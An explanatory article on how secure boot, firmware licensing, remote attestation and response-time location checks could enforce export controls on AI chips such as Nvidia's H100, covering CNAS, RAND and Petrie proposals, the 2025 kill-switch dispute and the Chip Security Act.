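# Secure boot as a foundation for governing AI chips through hardware

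## How secure boot works on an AI chip

Each time a device starts, secure boot checks that an approved party has signed the device's firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. Firmware that fails the check does not run. Phones, laptops and cars have versions of secure boot, and so do AI chips, the processors specialised for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Its original purpose is to stop malicious code from running early in start-up. Since 2023, writers on AI governance, chiefly at the American think tanks CNAS (the Center for a New American Security) and RAND, have proposed enforcing export controls through mechanisms that build on it.

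Export controls can forbid a manufacturer to ship a chip to a given buyer, but they don't disable a chip that a permitted buyer later resells across a border. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) reported that AI chip smuggling was already happening and could grow significantly. It proposed a hardened security module for every high-performance data centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required one, its operating licence was current. Firmware has to read the licence or respond to a location check, and an owner who can install their own firmware can leave that code out.

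### The check, step by step

The cryptography starts with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A digital signature ties a hash to whoever approved the file. The manufacturer uses a secret number, the signing key, to turn the firmware's hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature fits that exact firmware, but can't use the public key to make a new signature. A chip therefore needs no secret to check its firmware, and someone who opens a chip and reads out the public key still can't sign other firmware.

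Checking code itself requires code, so secure boot has to start with a part that nothing earlier has checked. This part is the root of trust, the hardware that makes the first check and that the whole design trusts without checking. It usually includes a small program in read-only memory (ROM), which the manufacturer fixes in the silicon and no update can alter.

Bryan Kelly of Microsoft edited a general specification of the process for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data centre hardware. In the flow set out by Kelly, in *Hardware Secure Boot*, the manufacturer first burns a hash of its public key into the chip's fuses, tiny elements that can change state once and never change back. The hash needs 384 bits, against at least 3,072 for a key of the common RSA type, so it takes up much less room. A start-up then runs like this:

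1. The ROM program copies the public key and the first piece of firmware from flash storage into the chip's internal memory. It checks this internal copy, so nobody can swap the firmware between the check and the moment it runs.
2. It computes the hash of the public key and compares it with the hash in the fuses. An outsider's key fails here.
3. It computes the hash of the firmware and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits.
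4. It compares a version number in the signed material with a record in the hardware, and rejects anything too old.
5. It hands control to the firmware, which checks the next piece in the same way before starting it.

Engineers call the resulting sequence a chain of trust. A failed check doesn't have to ruin the chip. In Kelly's description, the device looks for another copy of the firmware and enters a recovery routine. That routine must also require valid signatures, or an attacker could deliberately break the normal start-up and get in through recovery.

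Manufacturers also need a way to retire a key that leaks. In the arrangement Kelly recommends, the root key anchored in hardware signs only a list of other keys, and those keys sign the firmware. The root key, which is the most valuable, can then stay offline nearly all the time. If a key in daily use leaks, the manufacturer issues a new signed list and the chip stops accepting the old one. Permanently retiring a root key uses up fuses. One byte of fuses can invalidate eight keys, but the last valid key can't be retired, because a chip with no valid key could never start again. The chip's designer therefore decides in advance how many compromised root keys can be retired.

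### Old firmware with a valid signature

If a manufacturer signs version 6 of its firmware and later fixes a flaw in version 7, the signature on version 6 remains valid, so a chip that checks only the signature will still accept the flawed version. Nvidia's *Ratcheting*, a page of documentation for its automotive chips, gives this as the reason for rollback protection. This protection uses a hardware counter that can only increase, and it makes the chip refuse firmware older than a set version.

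Suppose the counter is at 7. If the owner tries to load version 6, the chip rejects it because 6 is below 7, even though its signature is genuine. The chip accepts version 8, but accepting it doesn't raise the counter. Until the counter is raised to 8, an owner who has learned of a useful flaw in version 7 can reinstall that version, and the chip will start it.

Designs differ in when they raise the counter. In one of Kelly's examples, the ROM program burns the next fuse after authenticating a key list that is numbered one higher than the current one and contains an instruction to revoke. Nvidia's notes on bootloader ratcheting describe a looser arrangement. The start-up software first checks an opt-in fuse, a check that only software enforces, and then the chip's supply voltages and temperature. If the conditions are wrong, it continues booting without raising the counter and tries again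 at the next boot. Waiting is sensible because a chip that raises its counter while its backup firmware is still the old version can no longer start from the backup. A regulator who expects the owner to be the attacker will still want to know how long the delay lasts and whether the owner can prolong it.

There is less public evidence for data centre chips. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* covers HGX Hopper systems, its multi-GPU server boards, when customers use them with its Secure AI features. It lists downgrading these systems from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier as "not supported". That may mean that a fuse counter blocks the older firmware, or only that Nvidia will not help customers who try to install it.

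### The sequence on Nvidia's chips

Nvidia built up its version of secure boot over several generations. It introduced firmware authentication with the Volta V100, according to its post *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI*. The Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip, for instance by altering its voltage, to make it skip a step. Hopper, the generation of the H100, added an on-chip root of trust and measured boot, which records the firmware that loads.

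Nvidia's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), states that the GPU executes only firmware that Nvidia has signed and that, once the firmware has loaded, hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset. Most of the detail about which component checks which comes from other sources. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They intercepted the launch sequence that Nvidia's open-source driver manages on an H100, then compared what they saw with Nvidia's patents and public statements.

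One of those statements comes from a thread on Nvidia's developer forum about the Hopper chips' root of trust, in a reply that Gu and colleagues attribute to an Nvidia engineer. In the engineer's account, the boot chain begins outside the GPU with a separate security chip on the board, a Microchip CEC1736 that Nvidia calls the CEC. The CEC controls the flash storage that holds the firmware. It authenticates and loads the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor inside the GPU. The FSP's boot ROM then authenticates the same firmware again. The engineer added "if present" after the CEC's name, so some boards evidently rely on the internal check alone.

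The next steps are better documented because driver developers need the details. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the server's main processor, and finishes its own secure boot before the driver loads. The driver sends it a single message containing the memory address of the next piece of firmware, the FMC, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP verifies and starts the FMC, which in turn verifies and starts GSP-RM, the main control firmware. GSP-RM runs on another processor inside the GPU, the GSP, and manages the GPU's resources. On the older Ampere chips, the driver had to coordinate several stages across more than one processor.

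The server's driver delivers the firmware in this arrangement, and the owner controls the server. If the owner alters the firmware on the way, it should fail the FSP's check. But the public key travels in the same message as the firmware, so an attacker could sign altered firmware with their own key and send that key along. The check is therefore useful only if the FSP compares the key with a reference inside the chip, as in step 2 above. The Linux kernel documentation does not describe that comparison. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention a key fused onto the GPU, but not how the FSP uses it to verify the key in the message.

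The end of the chain is less certain. The engineer on the forum put a fourth processor, SEC2, after the GSP, but Gu and colleagues could not observe that handover because it happens inside the GPU. They inferred from the driver's code that SEC2 can also start the GSP on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. The Linux kernel documentation, which covers both generations, describes no role for SEC2 in starting the GSP. Both accounts could be right if Blackwell products differ, but outsiders cannot yet be sure which component a licence check would have to trust.

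### Blocking, recording and reporting

Secure boot stops a chip from loading firmware that fails its checks, while measured boot only records a hash of each piece of firmware as it loads. Remote attestation sends this record to a distant party in a report that the chip signs, so the party can tell which chip it is and what firmware it runs. In the version example, a chip whose counter stands at 7 will start version 7 even after the manufacturer has announced a flaw in it, because that version still passes secure boot's checks. Measured boot records the hash of version 7, and a verifier who receives the report can see that the firmware is outdated and refuse to deal with the chip, though the chip keeps running. A regulator could use such reports as evidence.

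Nvidia developed its GPU attestation for confidential computing, a mode in which a processor handles data in a protected area that the server's operator cannot read or alter. The operator can switch this mode on or off, whereas the FSP checks firmware as part of the GPU's normal start-up.

### Who holds the keys

On personal computers, Secure Boot is a feature of UEFI, the standard firmware interface between the hardware and the operating system. According to NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), the firmware runs a start-up program only if it matches an entry on an allow list and none on a deny list. A Key Exchange Key authorises changes to the lists, and a Platform Key authorises changes to the Key Exchange Keys.

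A PC's owner can decide which software secure boot allows. Most PCs come with keys from Microsoft and the system vendor, but the owner can replace them, and some machines ship with the check turned off. The NSA describes the aim as restricting start-up programs to those that the system's owner trusts. An AI chip in an export-control scheme needs nearly the opposite, a check that works even if the owner tries to get around it.

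Nvidia's GPUs come closer to that. Nertney and Mandakolathur name Nvidia's signature as the required one and describe no way for a customer to substitute another. Nvidia also states in *NVIDIA Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* (2026) that the certificates identifying its external security chips all descend from an Nvidia root certificate, and that it supports no alternatives. The GPU's check is separate from the server's. When an update to the H100's CEC firmware fails on one server model, Dell's *PowerEdge: XE8640 GPU ERoT Update Failed* tells the owner to disable Secure Boot in the server's BIOS, but that setting governs what the server's own processor will start and does not give the owner a key that the GPU accepts.

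Large buyers of data centre hardware have asked to control secure boot themselves. Kelly's specification, whose contributors include engineers from Google, Facebook and Microsoft, requires that a device let its owner take complete control, and it forbids manufacturers to keep master unlock keys. A chip that fully met those terms could not enforce a rule against its owner, who could sign firmware with the rule removed. The specification also allows a compromise in which firmware needs both the manufacturer's and the customer's signatures. The customer could then block firmware it distrusted but could not install its own without the manufacturer's signature. It could also block an update that a regulator wanted, unless something else forced the chip to stay current.

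### What a valid signature proves

Even when the right people hold the signing keys, a signature shows only who approved the firmware and that nobody has changed it since, not whether the firmware is any good. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) points out that secure boot on Nvidia's chips cannot guarantee that authentic firmware is free of vulnerabilities, or that the manufacturer has not since revoked it. If Nvidia signs firmware with a mistake in its licence check, every chip will still start that firmware.

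Secure boot also does not check where the chip is or who owns it. A smuggled H100 with genuine firmware starts normally. Secure boot impedes smuggling only when the signed firmware contains a rule that the smuggler cannot satisfy.

Secure boot does not check the programs that users run on top of the firmware. Once the firmware is running, the GPU accepts work from the server's driver, and Nvidia's boot chain does not require a customer's training code to be signed. The same approved firmware can run a weather simulation or a training run that breaks the terms of an export licence.

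## Using secure boot to enforce an operating licence

An operating licence is a signed file that an AI chip needs to keep working normally. The chip would need a new one every few days, weeks or months, so the licence would still limit the chip after it had been exported. A government grants an export licence, by contrast, to a seller before a shipment. For example, a US rule on exports to China in the Federal Register (2026) makes applicants for an export licence certify that their chips fall below a performance limit and that supply within the United States is sufficient, but those statements put no limit on the chip once it has arrived.

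When the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips in October 2023, it invited proposals for hardware that could enforce its rules. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, asked for "hardware-based technical solutions" that could limit the training of large AI models with worrying capabilities. It also raised the possibility of exempting chips that had them. Two think tanks, CNAS and RAND, each published a paper on the idea in January 2024.

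### The CNAS and RAND proposals

In their CNAS report, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed the security module described earlier. It would tie the chip's operation to a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, much as some software stops working when a subscription lapses. The regulator could deny renewal if it found that the owner had acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement, or if the user refused a legally required check. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a later CNAS primer for policymakers, describes similar commercial products from Intel and IBM that let the seller deactivate certain chip features remotely.

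Aarne and his co-authors wanted a staged rollout. Firmware updates would come first, adding an early form of licence to chips already due to go to places with a high risk of diversion. Next would come tamper-evident hardware, on which interference leaves lasting traces that occasional inspections could catch. Later generations would move towards tamper-proof hardware, which makes inspections less necessary. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years of serious technical effort, and that hardware security would be the main difficulty.

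The estimate assumes that firms want to do the work. To give them a reason, the report recommended that the Commerce Department promise access to export markets in return for specified security features. The department might agree not to extend controls to new countries, or treat applications to sell to lower-risk Chinese customers more favourably. The report also asked for a White House order setting up a working group under NIST, the US standards agency, and for a public prize for finding security flaws in existing chips. It acknowledged that the licence could not work alone, because the regulator would be renewing licences without knowing who was using the chips unless someone kept track of who owned each chip and, in some places, inspected it.

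RAND's paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues, took up the request directly. Its stated subject is technical features that could exempt products from export control categories 3A090 and 4A090, which cover AI chips and the computers containing them. One mechanism it covers is offline licensing, in which, according to the CNAS primer, the chip uses up its licence as it performs operations, then slows down or turns off. The licensing is "offline" because the owner can fetch the licence separately and load it, without anyone needing a live connection to the chip.

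RAND's other mechanism, the "fixed set", restricts which chips can work together. Training a frontier model takes a large number of chips exchanging data at high speed, so limiting fast connections would make a large training run much harder while leaving small groups of chips useful for most jobs. The primer gives two ways to build it. Each chip could hold a list of approved chips, exchange identities with any chip it connects to, and slow or reject the connection if that chip is not on the list. Or the chips could count how many devices share their high-speed network and restrict themselves above a set number. Either way, the exporter could update the limits later. One advantage is that a buyer who respects the limit never has to renew a licence, but if the limit is in firmware, it depends on secure boot just as a licence does.

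According to the primer, the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill in July 2024 directing the Commerce Department to report on the feasibility of such mechanisms. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* later proposed the same bargain, listing offline licensing and fixed sets among the features that could help a chip qualify for easier export.

### A licence in firmware, step by step

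Neither think tank described a specific licensing design in much technical detail. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, tried to design the simplest scheme that might work, and one that a manufacturer could deliver to existing chips as a firmware update.

Petrie's licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains the number of clock cycles it allows, the identity of the chip it is for, and a licence number. Petrie chose clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can count them and they track time in use fairly closely. The count doesn't show what the chip is computing, so this licence can turn a chip on or off but can't permit weather simulations while forbidding training runs.

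After secure boot, the firmware searches the chip's memory for a valid licence. The licence must match the chip's identity, have a higher number than any licence already used, and specify a sensible allowance (not a negative one, for example). Its signature must also verify against the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware file. If no licence passes these checks, the chip reports that it has none and does not compute.

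When a licence passes, the chip records the licence's number as used and then adds the allowance to a meter. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

An owner who could run altered firmware could get around the licence in several ways. They could replace the regulator's public key with their own and sign their own licences. They could make the firmware accept a licence meant for a different chip, and so run thousands of chips on one licence. They could also stop the firmware from recording used licences, so that a single licence would last forever, or make it ignore the meter, so that the chip would never halt. Secure boot blocks all of these changes because any edit to the firmware breaks the manufacturer's signature, and the chip won't run firmware without a valid one.

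A simpler way to evade the licence check is to run older firmware, which needs no alteration. A version that the manufacturer signed before licensing existed has a genuine signature but no licence check. Rollback protection blocks it only if the chip's version counter has been raised above that version. The manufacturer can raise the counter on new chips before sale. Chips already in data centres need both the new firmware and a higher counter, and both require the owner's cooperation. If the owner installs the update but the counter is unchanged, they can show an inspector the licensing firmware and return to the old version at the next restart.

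Petrie proposes having the chip report its counter in a signed attestation, and adding that field if current reports lack it. To persuade owners to update, he suggests legislation, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment for future purchases. These measures would work on a large cloud company that expects to buy more chips. A smuggler who already has the chips may want neither a warranty nor an export licence, and can leave the old firmware in place.

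Once the licensing firmware is on a chip, the regulator has some leverage over later updates, because it can withhold the next licence until the owner installs a fix. But if the flaw lets the owner skip the licence check, withholding a licence achieves nothing. Petrie warns that one flawed release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips last updated before the fix. Rohlf (2024), in a critique of the CNAS and RAND proposals, worries more about flaws in shared firmware than about attacks on individual chips, because a programming error needs finding only once, whereas the cost of extracting a different secret from each chip with special equipment grows with the number of chips. He accepts that firmware is cheaper and more flexible than dedicated hardware, but thinks either kind of mechanism would have to be nearly perfect to be worth much over the long term.

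### Could the H100 do this?

Petrie thought that existing chips might support his design within a year. He estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version, but noted that the actual time depended on chip details that manufacturers do not publish. His main evidence for the H100 was an Nvidia product brief that lists firmware authentication, rollback protection and key revocation as functions of the CEC, the security chip on the board.

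This is reasonable evidence that the H100 has the right kinds of protection, but it leaves much unresolved. According to the brief, these functions are in a chip outside the GPU, and the Nvidia engineer's forum reply quoted earlier implies that some boards lack that chip. Petrie also could not tell how much protected memory was free for recording used licences. A year later, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still introduced offline licensing with the words "In the future".

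A chip that keeps its list of used licences in ordinary flash storage is open to a replay attack, in which the owner copies the storage, uses a licence, then restores the earlier copy so that the licence looks unused. Signing the list doesn't help, because the old copy has a valid signature too. Petrie therefore prefers to record used licences in fuses, like the firmware version counter, because fuses can't be reset. But he guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits, which would limit how many licences it could record.

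He does not work out what this means for the length of a licence, but the arithmetic is short. His example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. At a steady 1.755 GHz, a realistic speed for an H100, it lasts:

10^15 ÷ (1.755 × 10^9 per second) ≈ 570,000 seconds ≈ 6.6 days

Suppose the chip has 100 spare bits and each licence uses one. Licences of that size would use them all up in about 660 days, well short of a data centre chip's useful life. For the bits to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days, or 2.8 × 10^15 cycles. With only 10 spare bits, each licence would have to cover six months.

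Restarts make the problem worse because, in Petrie's design, whatever remains of a licence disappears when the chip loses power. Each power-up therefore needs a new licence and burns another bit. A chip with 100 bits could power up only 100 times, however much use each licence allowed. If its operator powered it down once a week, the bits would run out in less than two years. Saving the unused part of a licence would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner can't, which is harder to provide than fuses.

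Longer licences also mean that a regulator must wait longer to cut off a diverted chip. If it learns of the diversion the day after a renewal, the smuggler can keep using the chip for another two and a half weeks under an 18-day licence, or nearly half a year under a six-month one. An owner who has saved up unused licences can continue for even longer. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licences, regulators ask for an attestation that earlier ones have been used.

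His fallback for chips without enough protected memory does not use the fuses. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a new random number. The owner passes the request to the regulator, and the chip accepts only a signed answer that matches it. Because the number changes at every start, old answers do not work and nobody can stockpile answers in advance. However, every restart has to wait for a signature, and an operator restarting ten thousand chips after a power cut would need ten thousand signatures promptly.

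### Who signs

CNAS left open whether the manufacturer or a regulator would issue licences. Petrie argues against giving the manufacturer this role, because it might approve a doubtful customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. He proposes that the regulator decide who gets a licence and sign it, and that the manufacturer distribute the licences from servers it already runs.

A single regulator's key is an attractive target for theft because anyone who has it can write licences for any chip. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. The CNAS primer likewise suggests that issuing a licence could require agreement from several parties, including governments and companies.

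The number of signatures a licence requires determines who can stop the chips. If three governments hold keys and all three must sign, a thief needs three keys, but any one government can halt every chip by refusing to sign. If two signatures are enough, a thief needs only two keys, and one government acting alone can neither halt the chips nor license them. A buyer worried about being cut off for political reasons should prefer the two-signature rule, as should a government worried about its partners. A government that wants to enforce its export policy alone will want the three-signature rule.

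None of these arrangements affects the manufacturer's own key. In Petrie's design, the regulator's public key sits inside the firmware and is protected by the manufacturer's signature on that firmware. Whoever controls the firmware signing key can therefore replace the regulator's key, or leave out the licence check, without any regulator's signature. Petrie recognises that someone could steal the signing key or persuade an employee to produce a modified version of the firmware. Even if several governments shared control of the licences, they could still depend on one American company for the code that reads them.

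One possible repair is to adapt the dual-signature arrangement in the Open Compute Project's specification, with regulators taking the customer's place. The chip would then accept only firmware signed by both the manufacturer and regulators. The manufacturer could no longer remove the rule alone, but it also couldn't issue an urgent security fix alone. Regulators would have to review firmware closely enough to know whether it still enforced the rule.

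### The dispute over kill switches

The argument became public on 31 July 2025, when China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had developed to comply with US export limits. Washington had allowed H20 sales to China to resume only about two weeks earlier, according to Tang's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025). In a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the regulator said that Nvidia's chips had "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies". It attributed this claim to unnamed American AI experts and also cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking, apparently referring to the proposed Chip Security Act. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors giving anyone remote access or control.

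The company followed with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which it published in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The post denies that such features exist and argues that nobody should build them. Its main technical objection is that a built-in control is a single point of failure that hostile actors could exploit. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its existence damaged trust. Nvidia also objects that users would not control a hardware kill switch. It accepts features like remotely wiping a lost phone because the user chooses them, but compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking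 brake.

The Clipper comparison fits a licence only in part. Clipper's keys could decrypt private messages, but someone who stole a licence-signing key could only license smuggled chips, which would not expose anyone's data. Nvidia's worry about a single point of failure applies more strongly to the service that issues licences. An attacker who kept that service offline would stop the chips of every law-abiding customer whose licence ran out during the outage. Long licences and a reserve of spare ones would protect customers from this, but both would slow enforcement.

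Proponents had answered some of Nvidia's objections before Nvidia raised them. Both CNAS papers say that these mechanisms need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. The first would confine them mainly to data centre chips, which would exclude many of the game consoles and casino machines that Nvidia lists as at risk. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed an open-source design that outsiders could audit and several governments would jointly control. Buyers would know about the licence check before paying for the chip, so "secret back door" is a poor description of it.

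The label "kill switch" is harder to reject. A regulator can stop a chip within 18 days by declining to renew its 18-day licence, unless the owner has other licences saved, and Petrie counts the power to do this in an emergency among the benefits. The CNAS primer says that offline licensing does not imply the ability to shut a chip down remotely at will, and it does not advocate that ability. Nobody sends the chip a command to stop. The customer gets some notice and can plan around the expiry date, which is a real improvement on a remote off switch, but still doesn't control whether the chip will work next month.

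Supporters of location checks can avoid this difficulty. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, replied to Nvidia that location-checking software would be under the owner's control and could not disable the chip or slow it down. Supporters of a licence that halts the chip can't make that argument, because the licence is meant to take the decision away from the owner. They have to argue that the loss of control is worth accepting, perhaps because some buyers would otherwise get no chip at all.

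Even with an open design and shared approval, a buyer would still have to trust that the chip it receives follows the published design and that the signing governments will refuse licences only for the reasons they have announced. A buyer in China would need some way to check the silicon as well as the source code. Adding signatories makes the governments' promise more credible only if the buyer trusts some of them, and a group made up of the United States and its allies would give China little reassurance. If China were a signatory, the United States would have to accept that the main target of its export controls had partial control over a licence meant to enforce them.

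## Using secure boot to prove a chip's firmware and location

An operating licence forces a rule on the chip's owner, but a government can also take the milder step of asking for evidence. A chip can sign a report of the firmware it is running, and the time it takes to respond to a message limits how far it can be from the sender. Neither check stops anyone from using the chip, but an investigator can use bad or missing responses to identify which chips to ask about.

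### Attestation as a procedure

Remote attestation takes place between a chip and a verifier, who might be a regulator, the manufacturer or a customer renting the chip. It usually goes like this:

1. The verifier sends the chip a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip gathers its measurements, the hashes that measured boot recorded as the firmware loaded.
3. The chip signs the challenge and the measurements together, with a private key that no other chip has and that should never leave the hardware.
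4. The verifier checks the signature with the chip's public key. It also checks a certificate in which the manufacturer confirms that this key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that the manufacturer publishes for its approved firmware.

The challenge stops replays, as the random number does in Petrie's fallback licensing scheme. If an owner saves a report from version 8, reinstalls version 7 and then submits the saved report, the verifier rejects it because it contains an old challenge. The certificate is needed because anyone can generate a key pair on a laptop and claim it belongs to an H100.

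Step 2 is the weak point because software on the chip helps assemble the report. An owner who could install altered firmware might make it send the published hashes for version 8, regardless of what was running. The chip's genuine key would sign the false report, which would pass all the verifier's checks. If the altered firmware could read the key, it could also copy the key to an ordinary server, which could then impersonate the chip. Secure boot prevents both attacks by refusing to start the altered firmware.

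Some designs get part of this protection without secure boot. The unalterable ROM program hashes the first piece of firmware before running it, and the chip derives its signing key partly from that hash. Altering the firmware therefore changes the key, and the manufacturer has issued no certificate for the new one. The owner can still run the altered firmware but can't get a valid report from it. That may be enough for a scheme that only collects evidence, but not for a licence, because firmware without the licence check would still run.

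### Location from response time

Approved firmware produces the same measurements in Shenzhen as in Texas, so those measurements can't prove where a chip is. GPS is a poor choice for this because its signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre and the owner can fake them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an attack on GPS that cost researchers about $200. It recommends timing the chip's responses instead. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

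A server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it, and the server times the exchange. Suppose the signed answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge left. The signal had to go out and come back, so it spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and about 300 km in a vacuum:

5 ms × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km (fibre)

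5 ms × 300 km per ms = 1,500 km (vacuum)

The responder is therefore within about 1,000 km of the server, or 1,500 km if the verifier allows for radio or laser links. The time the chip spends computing its signature also counts as travel time. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the 1,000 km limit for fibre, so a slow security processor makes the test less precise.

An owner can delay an answer, but that only makes the chip look farther away. IAPS therefore suggests a hard time limit, after which the verifier can't rule out that the chip is in a restricted country, so the owner gains nothing by stalling. Delay is more useful against a scheme that tries to pinpoint a chip from several servers' timings. In one study that IAPS cites, added delays moved a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of going undetected.

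A private fibre line makes answers arrive faster because it avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. It brings response times closer to the minimum set by the speed of light in fibre, but can't reduce them below it.

IAPS illustrates the method with real internet timings to a server in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts the chip within 933 km of the server and rules out China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which allows for any distance up to 4,848 km, so the chip could be in China and warrants further investigation. Shanghai is roughly 1,360 km from Osaka, and even a perfectly straight fibre would need about 6.8 milliseconds each way, so a smuggler in Shanghai couldn't match the Tokyo timing over ordinary fibre.

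If the test assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, this margin disappears. The Tokyo chip's 4.665 milliseconds would allow about 1,400 km, just enough to reach Shanghai, so an honest owner would fail. IAPS expects that to happen often, perhaps in more than half of cases. Assuming a slower speed causes fewer false alarms but relies on smugglers not building a radio or laser link. At either speed, a slow response proves little about where a chip is. IAPS reports that an average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

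The servers are cheap. IAPS thinks several dozen at most would cover the world, with a few on each continent far from restricted countries and roughly one per major city in places like East Asia. It tentatively estimates that each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the top of both ranges, 36 servers would cost $810,000 over three years, which fits its overall estimate of less than $1 million for several years. The per-server figures don't include the chipmaker's work on firmware or the salaries of people who follow up suspicious results.

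These location checks find whatever holds the key, which may not be the chip. If an owner extracts the key from a chip in Shanghai and copies it to a server in Tokyo, the server will answer on time and the chip will appear to be in Japan. IAPS states that the method depends on the chip keeping its key secret.

How much secure boot helps prove a chip's firmware and location depends on where the signing key is kept. Some chips could keep it in a circuit that makes signatures but never releases the key. Altered firmware on a chip in Shanghai could still get a signature from that circuit, but the signed reply would have to travel from Shanghai. If the firmware handles the key directly, someone who gets past secure boot once can copy the key, and the copy will keep working after the owner restores the approved firmware.

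A smuggler may also keep the chip off the internet. The location check then gets no report, which could also mean that the chip is broken or in storage. IAPS would treat missing reports as suspicious and pair the checks with a registry of who owns each chip and where it should be, so that it's clear whom to contact when a report is missing.

### What exists and what it can do

Nvidia's *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* (2025) announced optional software that reports the condition of a customer's GPUs to an online dashboard, mainly for maintenance tasks such as spotting overheating and failing parts. The software can read data from the GPUs but can't change their settings or operation. Nvidia repeated that its GPUs contain no kill switches or tracking hardware.

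The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, could also indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Reuters reported in December 2025 that the location feature would use response times and would come first to Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation features than earlier generations. Attestation matters because the customer controls the computer that runs the reporting program and could edit an unsigned report. But a smuggler has no reason to install the program, so for now it suits honest customers who want to show where their chips are.

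The most thorough assessment of location checks as an enforcement tool is a 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They assessed whether physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Feldgoise's interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, only physical inspections and response-time checks, a form of geolocation, met all four criteria, and the others all fell short on security.

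The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two on cost. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the other method. The simulations rank the methods but don't predict how many smuggled chips a real system would catch, partly because nobody knows how many there are. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise warned that such estimates rest on schemes that investigators have already detected.

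CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads, by flagging chips that aren't where they should be, and to make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise said that the extra cost might deter some smugglers but that nobody can know how many. He also said that response-time checks have serious limitations, and CSET recommends supplementing them with a small number of physical inspections. For example, a late response could mean that a chip is in China or just that it has a bad connection, and an inspector can find out which.

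A location check also can't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents GPUs in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, the GPUs pass because they are at the location listed in their export papers.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been considering whether to make such checks compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical reading by a non-lawyer, quotes the bill's main provisions. Exported AI chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that helps verify whether someone has illegally diverted them. The definition covers any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", and its first example is periodic on-site audits or inventories.

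Newsroom America lists the choices as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals based on response time. "Attestation" here appears to mean a company's statement, not a report signed by a chip. Rehman notes that one mechanism would be enough and that the Commerce Department would choose it.

None of these options requires secure boot by name, and inspections and company statements don't need any firmware. Secure boot would matter if Commerce chose response-time checks, because owners might copy keys or alter firmware. The bill requires companies to report evidence of tampering, including attempts to spoof or disable a mechanism. This requirement gives companies a reason to prefer a mechanism that is hard to tamper with, but it doesn't set a standard for tamper resistance.

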